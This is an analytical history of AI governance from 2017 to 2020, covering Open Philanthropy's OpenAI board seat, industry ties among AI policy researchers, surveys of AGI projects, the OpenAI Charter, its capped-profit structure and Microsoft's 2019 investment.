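Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post written soon after the grant was announced, argued that OpenAI couldn't have wanted the grant for the money. He thought OpenAI gained the approval of a respected AI safety funder, and Open Philanthropy gained a connection to a famous lab. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

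Hoffman was probably wrong that the money didn't matter. OpenAI's nonprofit raised only about $135 million in all, and Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of it if that total includes the whole grant. The exchange of approval that Hoffman described could still have happened, but Open Philanthropy had some bargaining power in 2017. That didn't last, because in 2019 Microsoft promised OpenAI a hundred times as much as Open Philanthropy gave in a year.

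Little is known about what Karnofsky did with the seat. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who seemed to know about the negotiations wrote that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and hadn't been trying to sell a seat. The discussion also includes a claim that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, and a warning that it is hard to show what any one director changed. He was on the board when OpenAI turned to investors in 2019, but the public record doesn't show whether he improved the terms or accepted a plan he couldn't stop.

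Open Philanthropy was soon supporting much of the field as well. It gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the total that Sandberg listed for the institute's first decade, although the hiring freeze left much of it unspent. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Later increases took the centre's funding to more than $100 million by 2025, and CSET has called Open Philanthropy its main funder.

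A researcher at one of these institutes who wanted to criticise OpenAI in 2018 therefore had to consider that Karnofsky, the head of their largest funder, sat on OpenAI's board. He may well have welcomed the criticism, but a researcher whose salary depended on the next grant couldn't be sure, and might have chosen another subject without being asked to.

### People and papers that crossed over

In its 2018 annual report, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding. In 2020 it named the same funders, except that the European Research Council replaced the Leverhulme Trust. None of the labs were among the funders thanked in its annual reports. GovAI's ties to the labs were mostly through people. Miles Brundage, who led a widely read Oxford report on malicious uses of AI, joined OpenAI in 2018, and Dafoe went to DeepMind in 2021. When Dafoe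 published his agenda, he especially thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, among others, for their help.

GovAI's work in 2020 shows how common these ties had become. According to its report for that year, GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, some of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, one of its main papers, had eight authors, six of whom worked at DeepMind. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause report, was at OpenAI by then. He also wrote about how antitrust law might apply to AI firms and how firms could regulate themselves without breaking it. An employee of an AI firm has an interest in both questions. The report named his employer beside each paper, so readers could take that interest into account.

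These ties arguably gave the researchers influence. A think tank has no authority over a lab, so it has to persuade people there, and they are more likely to listen to someone they know. Outsiders also need to know what labs are building to say anything useful about it. The best example is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report led by researchers at OpenAI. Nine of the 59 people who wrote it were GovAI researchers or affiliates. The report proposed ways for outsiders to check what labs claim about the safety of their systems. It would have been hard to write without people who knew how labs worked, and it could have caused difficulties for their employers. GovAI also said that the Windfall Clause had inspired an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit. But neither the report nor the initiative required any company to give up money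 or control.

The case that closeness to the labs softened criticism depends mostly on incentives. Someone who hopes to work at DeepMind in two years has a reason not to write that nobody should work there, and so does someone who needs the lab's staff to return calls. The effect could be strong even if everyone were honest, because people can choose which questions to work on without writing anything they don't believe.

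GiveWell said in its 2015 overview that advocating regulation of AI would be premature, since people understood neither the risks nor the options well enough. It also guessed that the public would see less need for regulation if computer scientists seemed to be paying more attention to the risks. A company trying to avoid regulation might have funded safety research for that reason. GiveWell had no such motive, and it thought that careful research would lead to better rules if they turned out to be necessary. Still, its guess implies that safety research could serve the companies' interests even when its funders were sincere.

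The evidence of close ties is much stronger than the evidence of bias. GovAI published little on whether a lab should answer to investors. Its researchers may have been avoiding the subject, or they may have agreed with Dafoe that relations between states mattered more. One could test for bias by comparing what researchers with and without ties to labs wrote about the same decision, but the field was so small that few researchers had no ties.

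### Studying corporate influence directly

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Baum considered what companies might do if worries about AGI began to threaten their profits, comparing AI with tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals. Companies in those industries only had to keep the safety of their products in question, not prove it, and they often did so by helping scientists who sincerely doubted the danger reach a bigger audience. Baum thought this would work even better for superintelligence, because nobody could observe it yet, many respected scientists already doubted that it would arrive or do harm, and AI companies were very rich.

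Baum found that the debate so far was mostly honest, so he wrote his paper as a warning about the future. The heads of the AGI labs weren't playing down the danger of their product as tobacco executives had. Musk, Altman and Legg had all said publicly that AI could be extremely dangerous. Companies could still gain from the debate, because a lab that says its technology could end the world also implies that the technology is very powerful, which may impress investors and recruits. Baum's theory doesn't cover this kind of gain, since it deals only with companies that benefit from doubt about the danger.

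Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, who was at Harvard Medical School, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first circulated in 2020. The tobacco industry had paid for academic research to improve its image, influence which questions scientists asked and find scientists who would speak on its side. The Abdallas examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of these (58%) had received money from a large technology company at some point. Of 33 who worked on the ethics of AI, 32 had some financial tie to the industry when the Abdallas also counted things like internships and second jobs.

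Funding is unknown for 52 of the 135 people, so the share who had taken company money could be anywhere from 36% to 74%. The count also treats a student fellowship from twenty years ago the same as a large grant from last year. It shows that a university would have had trouble finding an AI expert with no ties to the industry, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. The comparison with tobacco is also incomplete, because the worst thing the tobacco companies did was hide what they knew about cancer, and the Abdallas' counts don't show whether AI companies were hiding anything similar.

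A dispute at Google in December 2020 was more direct evidence of a company controlling research. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written a paper on the risks of large language models with colleagues and outside academics. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She objected and within days had lost her job. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The paper criticised a technology that mattered to Google's business, and Google could decide whether its staff put their names to it, which is more power than any grant to a university gives a company.

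Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, thought that employees had power of their own. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), he reviewed six years of campaigns by people who worked in AI. The best-known concerned Project Maven, under which Google helped the US military analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest in 2018, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Belfield attributed such successes to a shared culture, which helped AI researchers agree on what they wanted, and to a shortage of researchers, which made them hard for companies to replace. OpenAI's hurried pay rises of 2015 were a response to the same shortage.

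If Belfield was right, staff could hold a lab to its mission even when its directors wouldn't. Their power doesn't depend on the lab's legal form, and they know more about what the lab is doing than an attorney general does. But this power lasts only while skilled people are scarce. It also depends on what staff want, and paying researchers partly in shares gives them a reason to want what investors want. Staff protests can also fail. Google gave up a contract when thousands of people objected, but it didn't reverse Gebru's departure, which many employees also protested.

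### Critics who started from present harms

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. It approached corporate power by studying existing systems, such as facial recognition and software that helped to decide who got a job, a welfare payment or bail. Crawford had complained in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the rich white men who led the industry worried about superintelligence because little else threatened them, while AI was already endangering people who faced discrimination.

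These critics could measure the harm they objected to. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A company could check that result and correct its product. The people who worried about AGI had models and analogies, because what they feared hadn't happened yet. This made their claims much harder to test, but it isn't a reason to ignore them, since the danger they described might not allow a second attempt.

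The two groups also suspected each other of helping the companies. Someone at AI Now could see talk of extinction as a convenient distraction from a facial recognition contract. Someone who shared Baum's view would think that a scientist who called superintelligence a fantasy was helping any company that wanted to avoid rules on AGI. Both could be right, since a large company has many products and can benefit from different arguments about each.

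Critics of the industry were not always independent of it. Foresight Institute reported that DeepMind had helped to start AI Now. When AI Now opened, Whittaker worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft's research division. Whittaker later helped organise protests at Google, and left the company in 2019. Ties to a company evidently didn't stop either of them from criticising the industry, although both had the advantage of an established career.

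Some researchers tried to bring the groups together. Baum argued that the more important division was between people who wanted AI to benefit society and people who pursued it mainly out of intellectual interest. He thought anyone in the first group should want stronger norms and better policy, whichever decade worried them most. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, of Oxford and Cambridge, argued in 2020 that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combined several separate questions, such as how advanced a system is, how soon its effects will arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. Someone can worry about the distant effects of a simple system that exists today. Police facial recognition cameras, for example, could help keep a government in power for generations.

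The two groups feared different harms, from wrongful arrests to the end of the world, but their ideas about governing companies had more in common than their arguments suggested. AI Now said in its 2018 report that technology companies' internal checks were failing, and recommended putting ordinary employees on their boards. Dafoe's agenda, published the same year, raised the possibility of giving AI scientists a say in a lab's decisions. Either change would have given people other than the investors some formal power over a company.

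## Surveys of who was building AGI, 2017 and 2020

Before 2017, few people had checked who was developing AGI, though people had argued for years about how its developers would behave. Earlier surveys had described the technical designs of selected projects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active project and record who ran it and what it was for. He repeated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, with funding from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation. Goertzel and Marek Rosa of GoodAI, whose own projects appear in the second survey, commented on drafts.

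### How they counted

Both surveys relied on public information. The first drew on 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists of projects and extensive web searches, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a company database, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and followed up suggestions from readers. They searched only in English.

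They then read each project's website, papers and interviews and classified it by hand on seven attributes: type of institution, open-source code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. GoodAI's entry, for example, describes a private company in Prague that published some code, had no known position on military work, had the stated goals of helping humanity and understanding the universe, had a dedicated safety team, and was medium-sized (roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff).

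A project counted as active if it had any public activity in the previous three years, even an update to its website. It didn't have to show progress, because the research might be going on in private. Uber AI Labs therefore counted as active in 2020, although Uber closed it that year during the pandemic.

Deciding what counted as AGI was harder. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, unless the projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one by one. They also left out Google Brain because it concentrated on narrow AI, although it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. They admitted that their findings would be very different if AGI could come from deep learning.

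The counts therefore depend on what developers chose to call their work, and a company that kept quiet about its ambitions could be left out. Fitzgerald and colleagues also set aside 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and suggested that some might be using the term to attract attention.

### How much the field grew

Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 37 countries in 2020, an apparent increase of 60%. Most of that increase came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues looked again for projects active in 2017, they found 25 that Baum had missed, which raised the 2017 count to 70 projects in 36 countries. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 projects stopped and 15 started, so the field grew by two. With only the old search methods, they would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than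 Baum.

The corrected comparison may understate growth a little. Six of the projects that Baum missed had no public presence in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues could add them later, but not projects that were still hidden in 2020. If there were about six of those too, the field grew by about eight projects, or 11%.

Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 25 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and only two were as large as GoodAI. Four of the 72 projects had about 50 staff or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest projects had over 100 times as many people as the smallest, some of which were one person's hobby.

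This matters for the Oxford race model, in which more teams usually mean more danger and every team has the same chance of being strong. Staff numbers are only a rough guide to capability, but they suggest that it would be a mistake to put 72 into the equations. The number of serious competitors may have been closer to the half-dozen that Naudé and Dimitri had in mind. (Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't rule out that a small, poorly funded group would get lucky.)

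### Companies, universities and governments

The better search also found a different mix of institutions building AGI. This table gives the number of projects in each type of institution. A few projects belonged to two types, so the columns add up to slightly more than the totals.

| Type of institution | 2017, first count | 2017, revised | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
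| University or college | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Listed company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

Universities had almost twice as many projects as private companies in the first count, but private companies were well ahead in the revised count for the same year. The extra searching added 21 private companies and only one university project, partly because it used a database of companies. Baum had originally searched the academic literature more thoroughly than the business world, and so had found more university projects than company ones.

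The undercount could have misled policymakers. Baum concluded from the first survey that research policy had an important role, including review boards that could examine risky work at universities. The 2020 survey called for urgent attention to how companies govern themselves. That attention was already needed in 2017, because companies outnumbered universities then too.

There was also some real change after 2017. Private companies gained seven projects. Universities lost six, mostly because the academics who led them retired or moved to other work. Fitzgerald and colleagues wondered whether the rise in companies was evidence of what Baum had called "profit-R&D synergy", in which long-term research towards AGI also makes money in the short term. For example, a company might need a better memory system for its future AGI and be able to sell the same system to banks next year. It would then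 do more of the research, and it would have more to lose from a rule that slowed the research down. Fitzgerald and colleagues found hints of this synergy in 2020, but nothing like the profits that companies made from some other kinds of AI. General excitement about AI could also explain the new companies.

Governments had a small part in these projects. Nine of the 72 had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and nothing in the public record suggested that a military was pursuing AGI to gain a major strategic advantage. Thirty-two projects were based in the United States and five in China. Four more had Chinese partners or offices, and six of these nine projects with ties to China also involved the United States. These findings give little support to the fear of an arms race between states, which Dafoe's agenda had treated as the larger problem. But a government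 that wanted AGI for strategic advantage would probably keep its project secret, so it wouldn't appear in a survey of public sources.

### What the builders said they wanted

Only three of the 45 corporate projects gave profit as a goal, while 26 said they wanted to benefit humanity. Of the 15 academic projects, 12 gave intellectual goals, such as understanding how minds work. Baum had already found in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to work on safety. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues still found a cluster of companies that promised to benefit humanity and worked on safety, and a cluster of academic projects that did neither. They also identified a third cluster, of small private companies with various goals and no visible work on safety.

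Of the 42 projects based only in companies, 19 (45%) at least acknowledged safety problems, compared with five of the 13 based only in universities (38%). This is not what one would expect if the profit motive made developers careless, but the difference is small, and it would have disappeared if one more academic project had acknowledged safety problems. Overall, 18 of the 72 projects were active on safety, 12 acknowledged the issue without doing dedicated work on it, and four dismissed it. The other 38 had said nothing that Fitzgerald and colleagues could classify.

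The standard for being "active" was also fairly low. DeepMind and OpenAI qualified because they collaborated on safety research. Cyc, a Texas project that had been writing down common-sense knowledge since 1984, qualified because its commercial partner's website said that experts could check the software's reasoning. Susaro, a small company, qualified by promising that its systems would be almost incapable of becoming unfriendly, although its head had dismissed a class of AGI disaster scenarios as logically incoherent. These entries show that a project had addressed safety in public, but not whether it would delay a product to finish testing it.

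The academics may have said less about safety because they were building something different. ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human thought and a set of computer tools for simulating it. A psychologist who uses it to model memory has little reason to write about human extinction. But a company that tells investors it will soon build a machine as clever as a person is likely to be asked whether the machine will be safe.

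Companies also have reasons to sound public-spirited, because customers, recruits and officials read their websites. Honest and cynical companies would both write that they want to help humanity, since that is easy to say, so the statement does little to distinguish them. Not mentioning profit is just as uninformative, because people already assume that companies want to make money.

Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only what a project or its staff explicitly said about its goals, and ignored statements by its parent company. They classified Graphen, an American company that advertised "enterprise-ready" products, as humanitarian because it said it wanted to make an impact in real life. They thought its marketing suggested a profit goal but wasn't clear enough to count. Three companies, including GoodAI, explicitly said that profit was not a goal, but these were also only statements.

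The 2017 survey listed OpenAI as a nonprofit, and the 2020 survey listed it as both a nonprofit and a private company, because it had set up a company to raise money from investors. Its stated goal was humanitarian in both surveys, so the goals alone did not show the most important change in the conflict between mission and profit during those three years.

Public sources could also make relations between labs look friendlier than they were. Fitzgerald and colleagues cited joint safety research by DeepMind and OpenAI as a sign that AGI developers were at least partly working together, not racing. The collaboration was real, but OpenAI's founders had told one another in private that they feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. In the Oxford model, this kind of private fear determines how many precautions a team will give up.

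Statements of purpose can be useful even when they reveal nothing about motives. If a company publicly promises to put safety first, its employees can quote the promise when managers want to hurry. Evidence of motives would have to come from what projects gave up, such as a contract they turned down or a release they delayed. The surveys didn't record such choices, and most of the small projects had probably never faced one.

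### Goertzel's case against corporate AGI

In a 2017 article titled *The corporatization of AI is a major threat to humanity*, Goertzel complained about the wealth and political influence of big corporations. He told Big Think that many people at such companies were good researchers with good motives. But a listed company has a duty to its shareholders, and he doubted that "a company whose main motive is to maximize shareholder value" would do what was best for humanity if it created human-level AI.

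He thought the odds would be better if the whole human race owned AI and could develop it. Open-source software was the closest thing available. He hoped his own project, OpenCog, would become "the Linux of AGI", after the free operating system that people all over the world help maintain.

He was also concerned about the work an AGI would do as it became more intelligent. In Big Think's *The biggest A.I. risks*, he said he would rather see superintelligence emerge from a system that advanced medicine or cared for the elderly than from one that spied on people, coordinated killer drones or sold advertising. He thought beneficial work would improve the odds of a kind machine, but not guarantee one. Hibbard had feared something similar in 2003, when he imagined machines that learned to exploit lonely customers. This argument is mainly about what an AGI is used for, so it would also apply to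 an open-source project used mostly by advertisers.

The 2020 survey gives Goertzel some support. Of the 15 academic projects, 11 published at least some AGI code, compared with 16 of the 45 corporate projects. Those 16 were still more than a third of the corporate projects, and they included DeepMind. The survey counted a project as open if it published any code related to AGI, so a company could release a training tool, keep its best system secret and still qualify. Goertzel objected to companies keeping control, and the survey couldn't measure how much control they had given up.

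Karpathy warned that Google could copy OpenAI's published research and run it at a larger scale, and this warning applies to OpenCog too. Anyone with an ordinary laptop can run Linux, but an AGI might need hardware that only a few companies could afford. Bostrom's objection that open code makes the race closer would also apply.

Goertzel accepted profit-making. SingularityNET, the online marketplace for AI programs he launched in 2017, had both a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit branch by 2020, and said it would use its profits to apply AI for the good of the world. OpenAI had also combined the two forms, so both structures depended on whether the foundation or its equivalent could hold the business to the nonprofit purpose.

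### Who can change a company's conduct

If companies were going to build most AGI anyway, people needed ways to influence them. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) describes ways to do this with AI companies in general. It covers managers, workers and investors inside a company, and outside groups including business partners, competitors, industry groups and nonprofits.

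These people have different kinds of power. Managers can give a safety team the authority to stop a release. Workers can refuse to build something, as Google's did over Project Maven. Investors can make safety a condition of funding, and a partner that supplies computers can put the same condition in its contract. Competitors can agree on a common standard, so that none loses customers by following it. None of this requires a company to become a charity, and most of it doesn't require a new law.

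The survey's figures suggest where each approach could work. Only six of the 72 projects belonged to listed companies, so campaigners could rarely buy shares and vote at shareholder meetings. In a company of five people, the founder may be the manager, the main investor and much of the workforce, so mostly outsiders are left to object. Workers had more power at DeepMind and OpenAI, which employed many researchers who would be hard to replace. These were also two of the places where a safety failure was likely to matter most.

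The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described the paper's value as "mapping out the terrain of opportunities". Such a map doesn't show which approach is strongest or what happens when approaches conflict. For example, investors who want a quick return and workers who want a longer test both have influence, and the investors may win. The institute also corrected the paper's claim that corporate AI researchers published more than academic ones, when academics published substantially more. The mistake doesn't affect the list of people with influence, but it made companies look more dominant in research than they were.

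Cihon and Schuett, who co-wrote the paper, had connections to the industry. Baum introduced Cihon as an employee of GitHub, which Microsoft owned, and Schuett was an intern at DeepMind by August 2021. These connections could have helped them understand how companies make decisions, but could also have made them prefer reforms that companies would accept.

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum and Schuett later argued that people concerned with AI's long-term effects had relatively neglected corporate governance. Dafoe's agenda, for example, had no heading on who owned a lab. In November 2017, about 16 months before OpenAI announced its company for investors, the first survey had recommended attention to the politics and economics of corporate AGI.

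## OpenAI's Charter, capped profit and Microsoft's investment, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page list of principles, in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. The Charter doesn't mention investors, but its drafters probably had them in mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in March 2019 that the people involved had been discussing a new structure for more than a year.

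In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build AGI that benefited everyone. By that standard, OpenAI didn't have to build AGI first, so it didn't have to outspend its rivals. But it also wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. If the organisations that can afford the most computing build the most capable AI, OpenAI had committed itself to raising about as much money as its richest competitors.

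### What OpenAI promised in the Charter

OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary has a legal duty to look after someone else's interests. A child can sue a trustee who spends the child's inheritance on himself, but humanity can't sue OpenAI. OpenAI's directors already had to serve its charitable purpose, so the sentence added little to their legal duties. But OpenAI was also warning future investors and employees that their interests would come second.

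OpenAI also said that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would always act to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. This is a weaker promise than avoiding such conflicts. Paying researchers in OpenAI shares creates a conflict that Altman's 2015 plan to use Y Combinator shares would have avoided, but OpenAI could still say it was minimising that conflict.

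The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

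OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to succeed. It would often have to judge a project that kept its progress secret. OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis, so they could easily have concluded that DeepMind didn't qualify. They could also have put DeepMind's chances at 45%, or decided that their own lab was slightly ahead.

Nobody outside OpenAI had an obvious way to enforce this promise. Rivals had no contract with OpenAI. An attorney general would have had to show that OpenAI's charitable purpose required it to leave the race, and the directors could have sincerely answered that humanity was safer if OpenAI stayed in. Enforcement therefore depended on the board and on employees willing to protest or resign.

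The promise could still have reduced the danger if rivals believed it. In the Oxford race model, with a gap of 0.2 between two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the second team reliably drops out, the leader can take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. If a third team remains 0.5 behind the leader, the risk falls only to 50%, because the leader still has to stay ahead of it. The promise's typical trigger would also come late, when the leader might already have skipped years of safety work.

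In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left out this promise (Euronews, 2026), but the Charter was still on its website that June.

### A company with a ceiling on returns

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees became limited partners, who could share in the returns but did not run the business. Each signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Large purple boxes at the top of the paperwork stated this condition.

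These agreements gave the Charter some legal weight. If the board stopped competing in order to help a rival, an investor who sued would have to overcome the agreement they had signed. But the agreements did nothing to protect the public if the directors neglected the Charter to make more money, since the investors who had signed would have little reason to complain.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes at one time, and barred those directors from voting when the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. The board had eight members, so at most three could have stakes, leaving at least five to vote on such decisions, including whether to pay investors. But this safeguard depended on someone recognizing the conflict. A payout is an obvious case, while launching a product in June instead of December might look like an ordinary business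 decision and matter much more for safety.

A director could also have a conflict of interest without owning a share. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the company's first investors, and Hoffman sat on the board of Microsoft, which would invest in OpenAI that July. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, an OpenAI employee. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whether a foundation's investment or a spouse's shares counted as a director's stake. These ties show how hard it was to find directors who understood AGI and had no connection to the people who might profit from it, though they aren't evidence that either man voted badly.

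OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any return above that would go to the nonprofit, so if the stake earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

A TechCrunch article suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the original investment might have achieved many of the same goals. This table shows how much of the return on a $10 million stake would go to the nonprofit under each cap.

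| Return without a cap | Cap of 10 times | Cap of 20 times | Cap of 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 million | $400 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $900 million | $800 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.8 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $99.9 billion | $99.8 billion | $99 billion |

An investment has to grow by about 58% a year for ten years to reach the cap of 100 times its original value. Someone who bought shares when OpenAI was worth $1 billion, and kept the same percentage of the company, would not reach the cap until OpenAI was worth $100 billion. Alex Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared the capped return to that from investing early in a really good startup, though not in one of the most successful ever. Below the cap, these investors would do as well as in an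 ordinary company.

OpenAI expected AGI to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. The bottom row of the table shows a success on that scale, with the nonprofit receiving at least 99% under any of the three caps. The choice between a cap of 10 times and one of 100 times hardly mattered to the nonprofit's share if OpenAI was right about AGI, but it could decide whether the nonprofit received anything if OpenAI built only a very profitable software company.

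In a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave a second reason for the cap: without one, it might try to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose an investor can back a careful plan with a 50% chance of returning 100 times the investment, or a reckless plan with a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times. If either plan fails, the investor gets nothing. Without a cap, the average return is 50 times the investment for the careful plan and 100 times for the reckless one. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the reckless plan's average falls to 10 times and the careful plan's stays at 50, so the investor prefers the careful plan.

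The cap doesn't reduce an investor's incentive to rush when the possible returns are below it. If a hurried launch has a 60% chance of returning 50 times the investment and a careful one has a 40% chance of the same return, the investor prefers the hurried launch with or without the cap. A company is likely to face many choices like this long before it has AGI.

### Did OpenAI need investors?

OpenAI argued that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff. Sutskever wrote on Reddit that there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge" without massively increasing investment in computing. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI had to pay market rates for server time, while many competing labs did not because they belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses.

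Donors had given the nonprofit roughly $135 million in all, so it had little prospect of raising billions from them. It is less clear whether OpenAI needed billions straight away. Lambda, a company that sells computing for AI, estimated in 2020 that a single training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, would cost about $4.6 million at low cloud prices. The estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the computers needed to serve customers. Even so, donations could probably have paid for one such model, though not for the much larger ones OpenAI wanted to build next.

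Irpan, a machine learning researcher at Google, wrote his post the day after the announcement but didn't publish it until June 2020 because the argument had been so heated. He wrote that critics felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI for being free of ordinary companies' incentives. They asked what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap to 1,000 times, or stop directors with stakes from using their wealth to dominate the board. The worry about the cap proved justified when OpenAI removed it in its 2025 restructuring.

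Most supporters of the change thought there was a serious chance, at least 5% or so, of AGI in the near future. They saw the company as a necessary evil, because OpenAI would need enough money to influence how AGI turned out. Irpan thought the two sides were arguing about the wrong thing, because the critics understood OpenAI's reasoning but didn't think OpenAI believed it. If AGI was many decades away, a promise to share the profits from it looked like a way to raise money for a company that needed it.

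Irpan cautiously sided with OpenAI. He thought that if AGI came soon, it would be good that OpenAI had the money, and if it didn't, some investors would have paid for interesting research. He also thought a for-profit company could take extinction seriously, because "You can't make money if you're dead." But in the Oxford model, teams cut their precautions even though a disaster would ruin them all. Irpan acknowledged that profits make coordination much harder.

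Journalists and forum writers were often harsher. TechCrunch reported concern that the returns were "limited" in name only, and asked how OpenAI would now differ from the giant companies it had contrasted itself with. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, critics saw the 100-fold limit as a ploy to inflate investors' expectations. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News asked how a company could aim for returns greater than Google's without concentrating power.

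Brockman replied on the forum that AGI would create far more value than any existing company had. This explains the high cap, but it doesn't answer the question about power. If investors put in $1 billion at the full cap, they could receive $100 billion before the nonprofit got any of the excess, and $100 billion can buy a lot of influence. Clark told TechCrunch that little would change inside OpenAI, since Sutskever and Brockman would still lead the research. That might reassure people who trusted them, but the critics were asking what would happen if the people in charge changed their minds.

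### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. Microsoft (2019) said the partnership would build a computing platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and speed up OpenAI's efforts to create AGI. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI could spend much of the $1 billion on Microsoft's computing services, while Microsoft kept its claim on future returns.

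OpenAI (2019) wrote in its own announcement that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In March, OpenAI had hoped to build safe AGI before working out how to create a return, but by July it planned to make money sooner. The announcement didn't give the cap on Microsoft's returns, so outsiders couldn't calculate when the nonprofit would start to benefit.

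TechCrunch's *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI in new multiyear partnership* (2019) contrasted the exclusive deal with OpenAI's founding promise to "freely collaborate". OpenAI had told people in its Charter to expect less openness, but only for reasons of safety and security, and neither reason explains why it should buy its computing from a single company.

Microsoft may also have gained power over OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes an investigation by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations. The top demand was that OpenAI keep this promise, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed,"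 he recalled.

According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Tech Brew reported that the investigation drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. Such notes are better evidence than memory alone, but Amodei now runs a competing company.

If the provision was as he described it, the nonprofit's control had a serious gap. In March, OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing, but a few months later Microsoft, which had a duty to its own shareholders, could have blocked such a merger. OpenAI might still have been able to stop its own project and share its safety research with the rival, since neither requires a merger. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had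 to trust Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

### A reporter at the office

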